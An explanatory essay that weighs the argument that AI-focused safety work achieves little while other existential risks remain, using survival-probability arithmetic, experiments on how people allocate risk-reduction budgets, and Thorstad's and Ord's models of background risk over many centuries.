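# Reducing AI risk while other existential risks remain: the case for working on their common causes

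## The argument and what it claims

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which used it for dangers that are both global in reach and terminal in effect. Besides death, Bostrom counted permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment as terminal for a person. The counterparts of these last two for humanity are permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. A disaster that killed billions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

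Researchers usually discuss existential risks as a list, and AI now ranks high on it. In 2023 the chief executives of the biggest AI companies and the three most cited AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement, which ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* reproduces. The signatories called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Some writers argue from such lists that preventing an AI catastrophe achieves little if a pandemic, a war or some later technology can end civilisation anyway, and that effort should go to whatever keeps producing such dangers.

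The argument uses three terms. AI-focused work is research, policy and institution-building aimed at preventing an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Technical alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, is the best-known example. Risk-specific work is aimed at a single named risk, so it includes both AI-focused work and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against such weapons. According to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with the Oxford philosopher, the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. System-level work is an attempt to lower many risks at once by changing institutions, incentives, monitoring or resilience. One example, from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), is building institutions that investigate and manage existential risk as a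 whole.

### The four premises

The argument has four premises.

1. Humanity survives in the long run only if it avoids every existential catastrophe.
2. AI-focused work leaves the other existential risks in place.
3. Those other risks are large, or they keep recurring.
4. The risks share a generating process, and people can change it.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls extinction an "absorbing state", a term from probability theory for a state that nothing leaves after entering. The other existential catastrophes are absorbing too, because the term "existential catastrophe" implies permanence. But the premise doesn't show how likely any catastrophe is, so it supports the conclusion less than its place at the start of the argument suggests.

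The physicist Michael Nielsen gives a reason to believe premise 2, which is a factual claim. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), the text of a talk on artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks), he argues that the danger comes from deep knowledge of the world, whoever or whatever holds it. His example is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on the genetic sequences of roughly 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model performs very badly when asked for a virus that infects humans. But the model and its training code are public, so anyone can train it further on the missing viruses, and people who develop gene therapies have good commercial reasons to do so. Nielsen compares such safeguards to trying to make matches safe. Societies instead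 dealt with fire by changing the surroundings, through building materials, fire codes and alarms, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

The example also shows that premise 2 depends on how catastrophes are classified. If a terrorist designs a virus with an AI model's help, the result could be called an AI catastrophe or a pandemic. People who call it an AI catastrophe will count work against such misuse as AI-focused, and then AI-focused work does reduce some of the danger from pandemics. The premise is most plausible if AI-focused work means only keeping AI systems under control. Even then, it assumes that well-behaved AI would not help much with the other dangers, which many people who work on AI dispute.

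Premise 3 joins two claims with an "or", and they matter in different ways. The claim that the other risks are large concerns the near future. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts total existential risk this century at about one in six, and the risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in 30. These figures are one careful person's judgements, since there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to measure a frequency.

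The claim that risks recur is about the long run, so it can be true even if the danger in any one century is modest. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Nielsen points out that they have not been used in war in the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then asks about the next 81 years, and the next thousand. He adds that on at least two occasions a single individual stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. Eighty-one years without another nuclear attack are weak evidence about the next thousand, particularly given those near misses.

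Premise 4 comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker on the future of civilisation. The generating process is the set of social and technological conditions said to keep producing new existential risks. Schmachtenberger calls these conditions "generator functions", and his examples include perverse incentives and short-term decision-making. His site Civilization Emerging argues that very heavy investment might slow the catastrophic risks "one at a time", but that they remain "inevitable" as long as the generator functions persist. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he applied this argument to AI. He said that dealing with one particular AI, climate or world-war scenario leaves little time before another emerges, because the situation is overdetermined, meaning that it contains several causes, each sufficient to bring about the collapse.

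The premise claims that the risks have a common origin and that people can change the process that produces them. The first claim at least has a theory behind it, though Civilization Emerging has to qualify it with "almost" because its own list of dangers includes volcanoes and collisions with near-Earth objects, which no incentive produces. The second claim gets much less support and is close to a bare assertion. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* declares a civilisation without these generators possible and, a few lines later, calls social change at the required level unprecedented. Nielsen, who shares the worry about dangers that keep coming, concedes that nobody is near having a convincing programme for dealing with them.

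Premise 4 is often presented alongside a different complaint about lists of risks. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, criticise research on existential risk for "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" and compare it unfavourably with the study of ordinary disasters. Civilization Emerging likewise objects that separate groups study separate categories and so miss the cascades from one category to another. The objection is fair, but cascades are not evidence of a common origin. An earthquake can start a fire, for example, even though the two have different causes. Someone could therefore accept everything these critics say about how risks interact and still reject premise 4.

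### "Must win every time"

Premise 1 can be shortened to the claim that humanity must win every time, while catastrophe needs to win only once. No one can clearly be credited with that wording. The nearest match is a statement by the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, which on 12 October 1984 bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying. The bomb killed five people, and Thatcher escaped unhurt. Later that morning, according to TheJournal.ie, the IRA claimed responsibility and warned, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always". The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* and the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) give the same words with different punctuation, so there is little doubt about the text. The idea that the statement influenced writing about existential risk is a guess based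 only on the similar wording.

The comparison is imperfect because the IRA was a single opponent that chose when to try again, and humanity faces no such opponent. The statement's last sentence is more relevant here. In it, the IRA promised that there would be no war if Britain gave Ireland peace. Leaving aside the threat, this follows the same logic as premise 4, because a target needs to be lucky every time only as long as something keeps producing attacks.

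The Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?* gives a milder version of the slogan. It compares Ord's one in six to playing Russian roulette once a century and puts the chance that humanity never reaches the year 3000 at five in six. The article treats Ord's figure as the chance of extinction, although his estimate covers existential catastrophes of every kind. The comparison also assumes that the odds stay the same every century, which premise 1 does not assume.

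### What counts as success

Much of the disagreement about whether "succeeding" with AI would achieve anything arises because the word can mean preventing an AI catastrophe, raising humanity's chance of surviving this century, or securing the long-run future.

Preventing an AI catastrophe addresses only one existential risk, and even that takes more than solving the technical problem of alignment. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics probably needs to strengthen them, but one who works on nothing else will at some point start to swim worse. Nielsen regards alignment as a similar subsidiary goal, which people have confused with the primary goal of making superintelligence safe for humanity. Even if a company built a perfectly obedient system, a military or a cult could still build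 or modify another one.

Humanity's chance of surviving this century depends on all the existential risks together, and it can improve by degrees. Research that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, and affects no other risk, improves that chance without solving the problem. But preventing an AI catastrophe in a way that makes some other catastrophe more likely would improve the chance by less than expected, or even reduce it. Nielsen thinks that much alignment work has this defect, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

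Securing the long-run future is a larger ambition than averting an AI catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord separates preserving humanity's potential, which means getting through the immediate danger, from protecting it, which means building lasting safeguards. Preserving is "akin to fighting the latest fire", while protecting means making changes to "ensure that fire will never again pose a serious threat". He calls the resulting condition existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low, though it need not be zero. Someone who averts an AI catastrophe has succeeded at the first task, but the second may have hardly begun.

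### Three conclusions

People who make the argument tend to run together three conclusions, which differ a good deal in what they require.

The most modest claim, the insufficiency claim, is that AI-focused work is not enough for lasting survival. It follows from premises 1 and 2 and a weak form of premise 3, that some other risk is big or persistent enough to matter over the long run. It doesn't need premise 4, because handling AI would still leave the other dangers even if each had its own separate cause. Ord accepts the insufficiency claim, and so does Nielsen, who writes that civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again". He uses alignment in a broad sense, to mean a civilisation's continuing ability to supply itself with enough safety, and he thinks that even machines that replaced humanity would face the same problem with their own successors. The signatories of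 the 2023 statement have little reason to object, since they named two of the other risks.

The low-value claim, that AI-focused work is worth little, is far more ambitious. It requires premises 1 to 3, with premise 3 strong enough that the remaining risks would wipe out most of what the work gains. It also requires a value judgement that is not among the four premises, namely that extra decades or centuries of human life count for little unless the long-run future is secure. Premise 1 also counts against the claim, because if humanity has to avoid every existential catastrophe, preventing one from AI is indispensable.

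The same reasoning also works in the opposite direction. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who thinks human extinction from AI may be more likely than not, holds that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Together, the two arguments imply that work on AI and work on pandemics are each pointless because of the other risk. That conclusion is wrong, because a patient with two life-threatening illnesses does gain from a cure for one of them, and how much depends on the chance of surviving the other.

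Schmachtenberger comes closest to claiming that reducing a single risk has little value when he says on The Jim Rutt Show that handling one scenario gains little time. The verdict depends on how little, since two years and two centuries would support very different conclusions. The written version, Civilization Emerging, is milder. It accepts that investment can slow individual risks and states an aim of working with all the existing organisations that assess them, which is hard to reconcile with thinking their work worthless.

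The remaining claim is the priority claim, that AI-focused work should rank below work on the generating process. It does need both halves of premise 4. It does not need the low-value claim, because AI-focused work could be extremely valuable and still come second. It also requires that an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would lower existential risk more if devoted to the generating process than to AI, which the premises do not establish. Civilization Emerging gives one reason to believe this, that the generator functions "have been nearly totally neglected everywhere". But neglect supports the priority claim only if more work would bring progress, and some problems are neglected because nobody knows where to start.

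Ord takes a more moderate position and recommends working on imminent risks and lasting safeguards in parallel. Nielsen does favour a shift, but his argument does not rely on Schmachtenberger's generators. He believes that, at the margin, safety work that builds governance and defensive capacity elsewhere in society is nearly always a better contribution than work that makes AI companies more central and powerful.

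The four premises also don't address timing. All four could be true and AI risk could still deserve priority, if changing the generating process takes fifty years and a catastrophic AI system is ten years away.

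## Surviving several risks at once: why the chances multiply

Premise 1, that humanity must avoid every existential catastrophe, determines how to combine the probabilities of separate risks over a single period, such as a century. If the risks are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the probability of each catastrophe during the period:

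chance of survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

"Survival" is shorthand here for getting through the period without an existential catastrophe of any kind.

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk can give a low result even when no single risk looks alarming. Ten independent risks of 5 per cent each leave a 60 per cent chance of survival. Adding the risks would suggest 50 per cent, which is too pessimistic because the sum double-counts futures in which two catastrophes occur.

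If AI risk fell to zero, the factor for AI would rise from 1 − r to 1, and the other factors would stay the same. If B is the chance of surviving everything except AI, the chance of surviving all the risks would rise from (1 − r) × B to B, a gain of r × B. The background risk, meaning the existential risk from all other sources, is 1 − B. Eliminating AI risk therefore adds the whole of r to humanity's chance of survival only if there is no background risk, and the gain shrinks in proportion as B falls.

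### AI and one other risk

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented figures of 20 per cent for AI risk and either 90 per cent or 10 per cent for all the other risks combined.

| Chance of survival | Other risk 90% | Other risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both risks in place | 8% | 72% |
| AI risk removed | 10% | 90% |
| Other risk removed | 80% | 80% |
| Both removed | 100% | 100% |

If AI risk is 20 per cent, removing it raises the chance of survival from 8 to 10 per cent when the other risk is 90 per cent, and from 72 to 90 per cent when the other risk is 10 per cent. The gain is 2 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second, so the claim that work on AI achieves little while other dangers remain is partly right. But survival becomes a quarter more likely in both cases. Removing an AI risk of r always multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − r), whatever the other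 risk is.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between work on AI and something with no bearing on survival, such as relieving poverty today, should look at the percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, because the expected benefit is proportional to it. The background risk makes no difference to a choice between AI and asteroids. An unsolved risk of nuclear war shrinks the gain from either project by the same factor, so it can't change which gain is larger, though it is a reason to work on preventing nuclear war.

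If the risks are independent, solving AI fails to help only if another catastrophe is certain. Even with a background risk of 99 per cent, removing a 20 per cent AI risk raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 1 per cent, which is an extra one in 500 chance of saving humanity's whole future. It might be reasonable to work on something else because it would help more, but multiplying the survival chances can't show that on its own.

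The calculation also assumes that existential catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* states explicitly. This is reasonable when comparing two causes of extinction, but less obviously so when comparing extinction with permanent tyranny. The calculation ignores timing too. If humanity escapes an AI catastrophe in 2035 but succumbs to a pandemic in 2095, the century still counts as a failure, even though billions of people had sixty more years. Anyone who values those years will think that removing AI risk is worth more than the table suggests.

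### When the risks are not independent

Ord covers the combination of risks in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Even *A critique of The Precipice*, written about that chapter by four participants in a fault-finding exercise, calls his mathematical treatment "very solid", though it has little confidence in the probabilities he uses. Ord does not assume the risks are independent. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". According to the notes, he recommends calculating the answer for independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks to see how much it changes.

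If AI risk is 20 per cent and another risk is 10 per cent, the gain in survival from removing AI risk depends a fair amount on how the two are correlated. If they are fully correlated, the other catastrophe would happen only in futures where AI would also cause one. Total risk is then 20 per cent, and removing AI risk raises survival from 80 per cent to 90, a gain of 10 points. If they never coincide, total risk is 30 per cent and the gain is 20 points. If they are independent, the gain is 18 points, near the top of the range.

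When existential risks are positively correlated, removing one is less valuable, because the futures saved from an AI catastrophe are disproportionately ones in which another catastrophe happens. For example, a society too careless to control its AI systems may also be careless about laboratory safety.

At a background risk of 90 per cent, full correlation reduces the gain from removing AI risk from 2 percentage points to zero. Every future with an AI catastrophe would also contain another catastrophe, so removing AI risk would save no one in the long run, even though one future in ten contains no catastrophe at all. This is an exception to the rule that AI work is useless only if another catastrophe is certain, and supporters of the argument ought to prefer this version. But it requires almost perfect overlap between the risks, which is a much stronger assumption than that they share some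 causes.

### Why two solutions are worth more than their sum

The table also shows that removing both risks gains more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. When the other risk is 90 per cent, removing only AI risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and removing only the other risk raises it by 72. Those gains add up to 74 points, but removing both risks gains 92.

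The missing 18 points are easiest to find by imagining a hundred equally likely futures. In 8 of them, neither catastrophe would happen. In 2 there would be only an AI catastrophe, in 72 only the other one, and in 18 both. Removing AI risk alone saves the 2, and removing the other risk alone saves the 72. Saving the remaining 18 requires removing both risks, because either one would still cause a catastrophe.

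Each achievement therefore makes the other more valuable. Removing AI risk is worth 2 points while the other risk remains, and 20 points once that risk is gone. No single share of the 92 points is the correct credit for AI-focused work, because the credit depends on which problem people solve first. Someone who expects the world to deal with pandemics and war eventually should value work on AI at closer to 20 points than to 2.

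The extra gain from removing both risks together equals the chance that both would occur, which is r₁ × r₂ if they are independent. If one risk is 20 per cent and the other only 10 per cent, removing the first alone raises the chance of survival by 18 percentage points, and removing the second alone raises it by 8. Removing both raises it by 28, just 2 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Complementarity gives some support to system-level work. Suppose a reform halved both the 20 per cent AI risk and the 90 per cent other risk. The chance of survival would rise from 8 per cent to 49.5 per cent, a gain of 41.5 percentage points. Halving AI risk alone would add 1 point and halving the other risk alone would add 36, so halving both adds 4.5 points more than the sum of the separate gains. But most of the reform's benefit comes from halving the larger risk, and a specialised project that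 reduced that risk slightly more could match it.

### The same discount for every risk

The discount applies to work on every other risk as much as to work on AI. In the table, removing the 90 per cent risk raises the chance of survival by 72 percentage points rather than 90, because an AI catastrophe still occurs in a fifth of the futures where that risk would have been fatal.

If the numbers are swapped, so that AI risk is 90 per cent and all other risks come to 20 per cent, eliminating pandemics, nuclear weapons and every other non-AI risk raises the chance of survival by only 2 percentage points, from 8 to 10 per cent. The same discount applies to institutions that would make civilisation safer in general but have no effect on AI. So the fact that other risks remain doesn't by itself favour either side. The choice depends on how large each risk is and how much anybody can do about it.

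*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to individuals. It recommends the cause in which a person would most reduce total existential risk, and warns that this may not be the cause in which their impact looks largest in isolation. For example, a researcher might be able to lower either the 20 per cent AI risk by one percentage point or the 90 per cent other risk by a fifth of a point. The AI work looks five times better in isolation, but when the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied, it adds 0.1 points to overall survival, while the other work adds 0.16.

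### How people divide a budget among risks

Few people find this intuitive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give a more extreme example. If humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80. The chance of surviving both starts at 1.6 per cent, and rises to 3.6 per cent with the first improvement but only 3.2 per cent with the second. This is because the first improvement multiplies overall survival by 2.25, and the second only doubles it.

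The three Princeton researchers tested whether people take this into account. They asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would change that likelihood. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120, which the researchers had generated at random so that the best answers ranged from an even split to putting everything on one disaster.

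The best way to divide a budget among several risks depends on s, the present chance of avoiding each disaster, and a, the amount by which spending the whole budget on that disaster would raise the chance. Elga and colleagues assume that every dollar spent on a disaster buys the same improvement. They call the ratio s/a the "complacency" with which to treat a risk. The first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio, because a dollar spent there raises overall survival by the largest proportion. As the chance of avoiding that disaster improves, its ratio rises. Once it equals the next lowest ratio, further money should go equally to both risks, and so on until the budget runs out.

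Suppose the chances of avoiding three disasters are 20, 30 and 45 per cent, and that spending the full $100 million on any one of them would raise its chance by 40, 40 and 50 points respectively. The ratios of starting chance to gain are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the best division is $55 million, $30 million and $15 million. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 2.7 per cent to 9.3 per cent. Spending everything on the third disaster, where money adds the most points, raises it only to 5.7 per cent. That would be the right choice if the aim were to maximise the sum of the three chances.

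Participants spread their money too evenly across the three disasters. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 when it is split equally. The best allocations averaged 0.83, but those made by the 783 participants in the original version of the task averaged 1.03.

The researchers also fitted a simple model of how strongly people respond to each quantity. Participants gave the effect of spending about four-fifths of the weight that the best answers required (2.39 versus 2.98), but they gave the existing chance of survival only about a quarter of the required weight (0.97 versus 3.63). People noticed where money would have the most effect, but they largely missed that a risk deserves more money when humanity is less likely to survive it.

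Changing the presentation didn't fix this. With 797 new participants, the researchers described spending as raising the chance of avoiding a disaster, instead of lowering the chance of the disaster as in the original version. With another 492, they also displayed the number by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which left participants little to calculate. Average allocations stayed close to the original ones, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The multipliers may have confused people, since 59 per cent of those who saw them failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

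Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that mean allocations did not differ between the versions, but they couldn't have differed, because the three shares in every problem add up to 100 per cent. The correlations are better evidence. An average can also look more even than the individual choices. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the average would be an equal split between the two.

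An overly even split may also lower the chance of survival only slightly. In the example with three disasters, dividing the money equally gives an 8.9 per cent chance of survival, against 9.3 per cent for the best plan. Entropy measures how people spread the money, so it can be far from the best plan's value even when the chance of survival is almost as high.

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were laypeople rather than policymakers. They also acknowledge that real spending usually brings diminishing returns, which would favour more even budgets than their rule does. They suggest letting decision-makers choose between complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total existential risk, instead of showing them one project at a time.

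### Repeated gambles with extinction

In other experiments, people face extinction repeatedly, so the chances multiply over time. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes one in which participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent risk of losing both their bonus earnings and the chance to earn more. Each £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round, so the first £0.02 removed 5 percentage points from a 10 per cent risk but only 1.25 points from a 2.5 per cent one. Yet participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and "went extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy. The error is similar to the one in the Princeton result, but this is not a replication, because participants did not have to divide a fixed budget among simultaneous dangers.

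Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, found that people coped rather better. Each of the 157 participants chose 100 times between a safe lottery, with an even chance of winning a penny, and a risky one that could pay 10 pence but carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who always took the risky option would have a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving all 100 rounds. When extinction wiped out everything earned so far, 57 per cent of participants survived, not significantly different from the 67 per cent that perfect play would give. When they could keep their earnings, 23 per cent survived, against 10 per cent under perfect play, so they were more cautious than the money justified.

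That task involved only one kind of risk, and participants decided whether to take it rather than how to reduce it, so the results don't apply directly to budgets. They do suggest that people can handle multiplying chances in some settings. The difficulty the Princeton researchers found may come more from comparing several risks of different sizes.

### When all the risks are small

These experiments show how people handle the product, but not how much it matters for the risks humanity faces. The illustrative problem in the Princeton paper has disasters with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which leave humanity less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. When Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco pointed this out and objected that the real risks of extinction in the near term are tiny. If so, the product and the sum give almost the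 same answer, and one can add up the reductions in each risk and put the money where it buys the largest reduction.

Vasco argued that even risks of 10 per cent are low enough for the multiplication to make little difference. Suppose one project slightly lowers one risk and another project lowers a second. The gain from the first project is its reduction in the first risk multiplied by the chance of surviving the second. If that chance is at least 90 per cent, the multiplication removes at most a tenth of the gain.

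Elga agreed, and noted that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in Appendix D. But he also calculated that if humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance produces a 10 per cent larger gain in the overall chance of survival than an equal increase in the second. If the lower figure is 80 per cent, the gain is about 24 per cent larger. He concluded that the difference is modest for risks with survival chances above 90 per cent.

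A 24 per cent advantage will rarely settle a real choice between two projects, because estimates of how much a project would reduce a risk are far less precise than that. It could settle the choice if the projects were otherwise equal.

The same arithmetic limits the case against AI-focused work. Ord estimates total existential risk this century at about one in six, so humanity has about a five in six chance of surviving all the risks, and at least that chance of surviving the non-AI risks. If the risks are independent, the non-AI risks therefore reduce the value of removing AI risk by at most about a sixth over the century. Someone who accepts Ord's total can't show by multiplying the chances that solving AI achieves little in that time. Multiplication alone would support that conclusion only if the non-AI risks totalled nearer to 90 per cent.

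## Risks that return: what one success is worth over many centuries

Ord's estimate of one in six implies that the other risks reduce the value of removing AI risk by at most about a sixth, but only if the calculation stops at the end of this century. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. To last that long, humanity has to survive ten thousand centuries, and its chances of surviving each century multiply together, just as its chances of surviving each risk do.

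Period risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe within one stated period, here a century, given that humanity has survived until then. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a whole span of periods. If the period risk is r in every century, humanity survives N centuries with a probability of (1 − r)^N, which gives

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A constant risk of 1 per cent per century leaves humanity a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 centuries. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, which is less time than *Homo sapiens* has already existed, is about one in 23,000. At 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 11 per cent.

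Confusing cumulative risk with risk per century can make a huge task look small. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024) takes an example from Bostrom. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. That holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century, if constant, would have to be below about two in a million. Many researchers put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher.

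### When survival can last

Any constant risk above zero makes the cumulative risk approach 100 per cent, but a falling risk need not. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 65 per cent. Nearly all the risk falls in the first four centuries, which humanity has a 67 per cent chance of surviving.

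In general, the chance of lasting survival is above zero only if the risk in each period is below 100 per cent and the risks across all periods add up to a finite total. In the example, they add up to 40 per cent. With a constant risk of 1 per cent per period, the total grows without limit, so the chance of lasting survival is zero.

Since 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), the chance of surviving is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than a half. The chance of at least one later catastrophe can't exceed that sum, so humanity has a better than even chance of escaping them all. Multiplying this by the chance of surviving the finitely many earlier centuries still gives a number above zero.

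Risk therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough. Suppose it is one in 10 this century, one in 11 the next, one in 12 the century after, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 9/(N + 9), which is about 8 per cent after 100 centuries and below 1 per cent after 1,000.

The finite-sum condition is a more exact version of Ord's idea of existential security, in which risk is low and stays low. If risk stays constant at a low level, humanity can survive for an immense time, but not indefinitely. One of Ord's suggestions is a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a diminishing share of a finite budget of existential risk, in effect making the finite-sum condition law.

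Nobody knows how to enforce such a law. As Thorstad points out, each generation suffers only a tiny part of the harm from an existential catastrophe, and none can punish a later one for carelessness. Lapses are also hard to make up for. If the target were one in a million per century and the present generation ran a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would each have to cut their risk to zero to compensate. Ord praised this part of Thorstad's paper and added that many people, including some who promote work on existential risk, neglect the importance of getting risk down and then keeping it down.

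### What surviving this century is worth

A success can be worth a great deal even if it doesn't make humanity safe forever. Ord devised a simple model of this value, and Tom Adamczewski set it out at greater length. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) then used the model to challenge the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

The model assumes that each century humanity survives is worth a fixed amount v, that the risk in every later century is a constant r, and that a catastrophe ends all value. If humanity reaches the end of this century, it gains v. It gains another v with probability 1 − r, another with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

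value of surviving this century = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Let S be the sum. Its first term is v, and humanity then has a 1 − r chance of being in the same position a century later, so S = v + (1 − r)S, which gives S = v/r. Reaching the end of this century is therefore worth 5v if the risk in each later century is 20 per cent, and 1,000v if it is 0.1 per cent.

The risk of catastrophe works like a discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord discounts the future only by this risk, which he expects to vary over time.

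Suppose work on AI removes 10 percentage points of risk this century and does not change the risk in later centuries. It raises the chance of gaining v/r by 0.1, where v is the value of a century of human existence and r is the risk in each later century. If r is 20 per cent, the work is worth 0.5v, or half a century of human existence. If r is 0.1 per cent, the same work is worth 100v, which is 200 times as much.

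Thorstad often measures a reduction as a fraction of the existing risk. If the risk is r in every century including this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f removes f × r, which is worth f × r × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is then worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, and eliminating it is worth only one century's value.

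A reform that lowered risk in every century would do better. Cutting all period risks by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, compared with a tenth of a century if the cut lasts only for the current century. Even a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth only 45 centuries, because a risk of 2 per cent per century remains. This weakens the hope that a general improvement in institutions would secure the long-run future.

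Later centuries may also be worth more than this one, if more people live in them or live better. If a century's value grows in proportion to time, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20 per cent and 50v at 0.2 per cent. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v respectively. Growth makes later risk matter more, because more of the value lies far in the future.

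But the population could shrink instead. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The future would then be much less valuable in total, and distant risks would matter less because most of those people would be born fairly soon.

### Pessimism about now and pessimism about later

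People who want more work on existential risk usually argue that the risk is high, and sceptics usually argue that it is low. Thorstad thinks that, without a further argument, each claim supports the other side. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk this century is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20 per cent in every century, but 0.5v if it is 0.2 per cent. The reduction is worth more when risk is low because humanity, if it survives this century, is less likely to be destroyed in a later one.

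This result doesn't separate pessimism about the present from pessimism about the future. If r₀ is the risk this century and r is the risk in each later one, cutting the present risk by a fraction f is worth f × r₀ × v/r. A high risk this century therefore makes action more valuable, as common sense suggests. Action loses value only if risk will stay high afterwards, and Ord's one in six doesn't show that it will, because it is an estimate for this century alone.

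Ord replied that he had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*, which notes that people tend to treat a low estimate of risk as a reason not to give it priority. So he and Thorstad agree about the mathematics but differ over whether risk is likely to fall. The mathematics depends on catastrophes being final, since the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck reach the opposite result for disasters that people survive.

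### The price of a year of life

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies the background-risk objection to a widely cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life. Their cost per year of life saved is

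C / (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of biological catastrophes per century, L the 10^16 years of life lost in each, and R the 1 per cent reduction.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out every other way in which humanity could die. He divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a non-biological part. Ten billion people live 10^12 years of life per century, so if the programme cuts b by 1 per cent in every century, the expected gain in years of life is

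10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

He also doubts that spending today can do much about risks in distant centuries. If the programme cuts b only in this century, the gain falls to

10^12 × 0.01b / r

The table gives the resulting costs under Models 2 and 3, Thorstad's names for two of the methods that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used to estimate N.

| Cost per year of life | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
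| Original estimate | $31 to $1,600 | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk 20%, cut in every century | $12,500 to $625,000 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk 1%, cut in every century | $30 to $1,500 | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk 20%, cut this century only | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk 1%, cut this century only | $3,000 to $150,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

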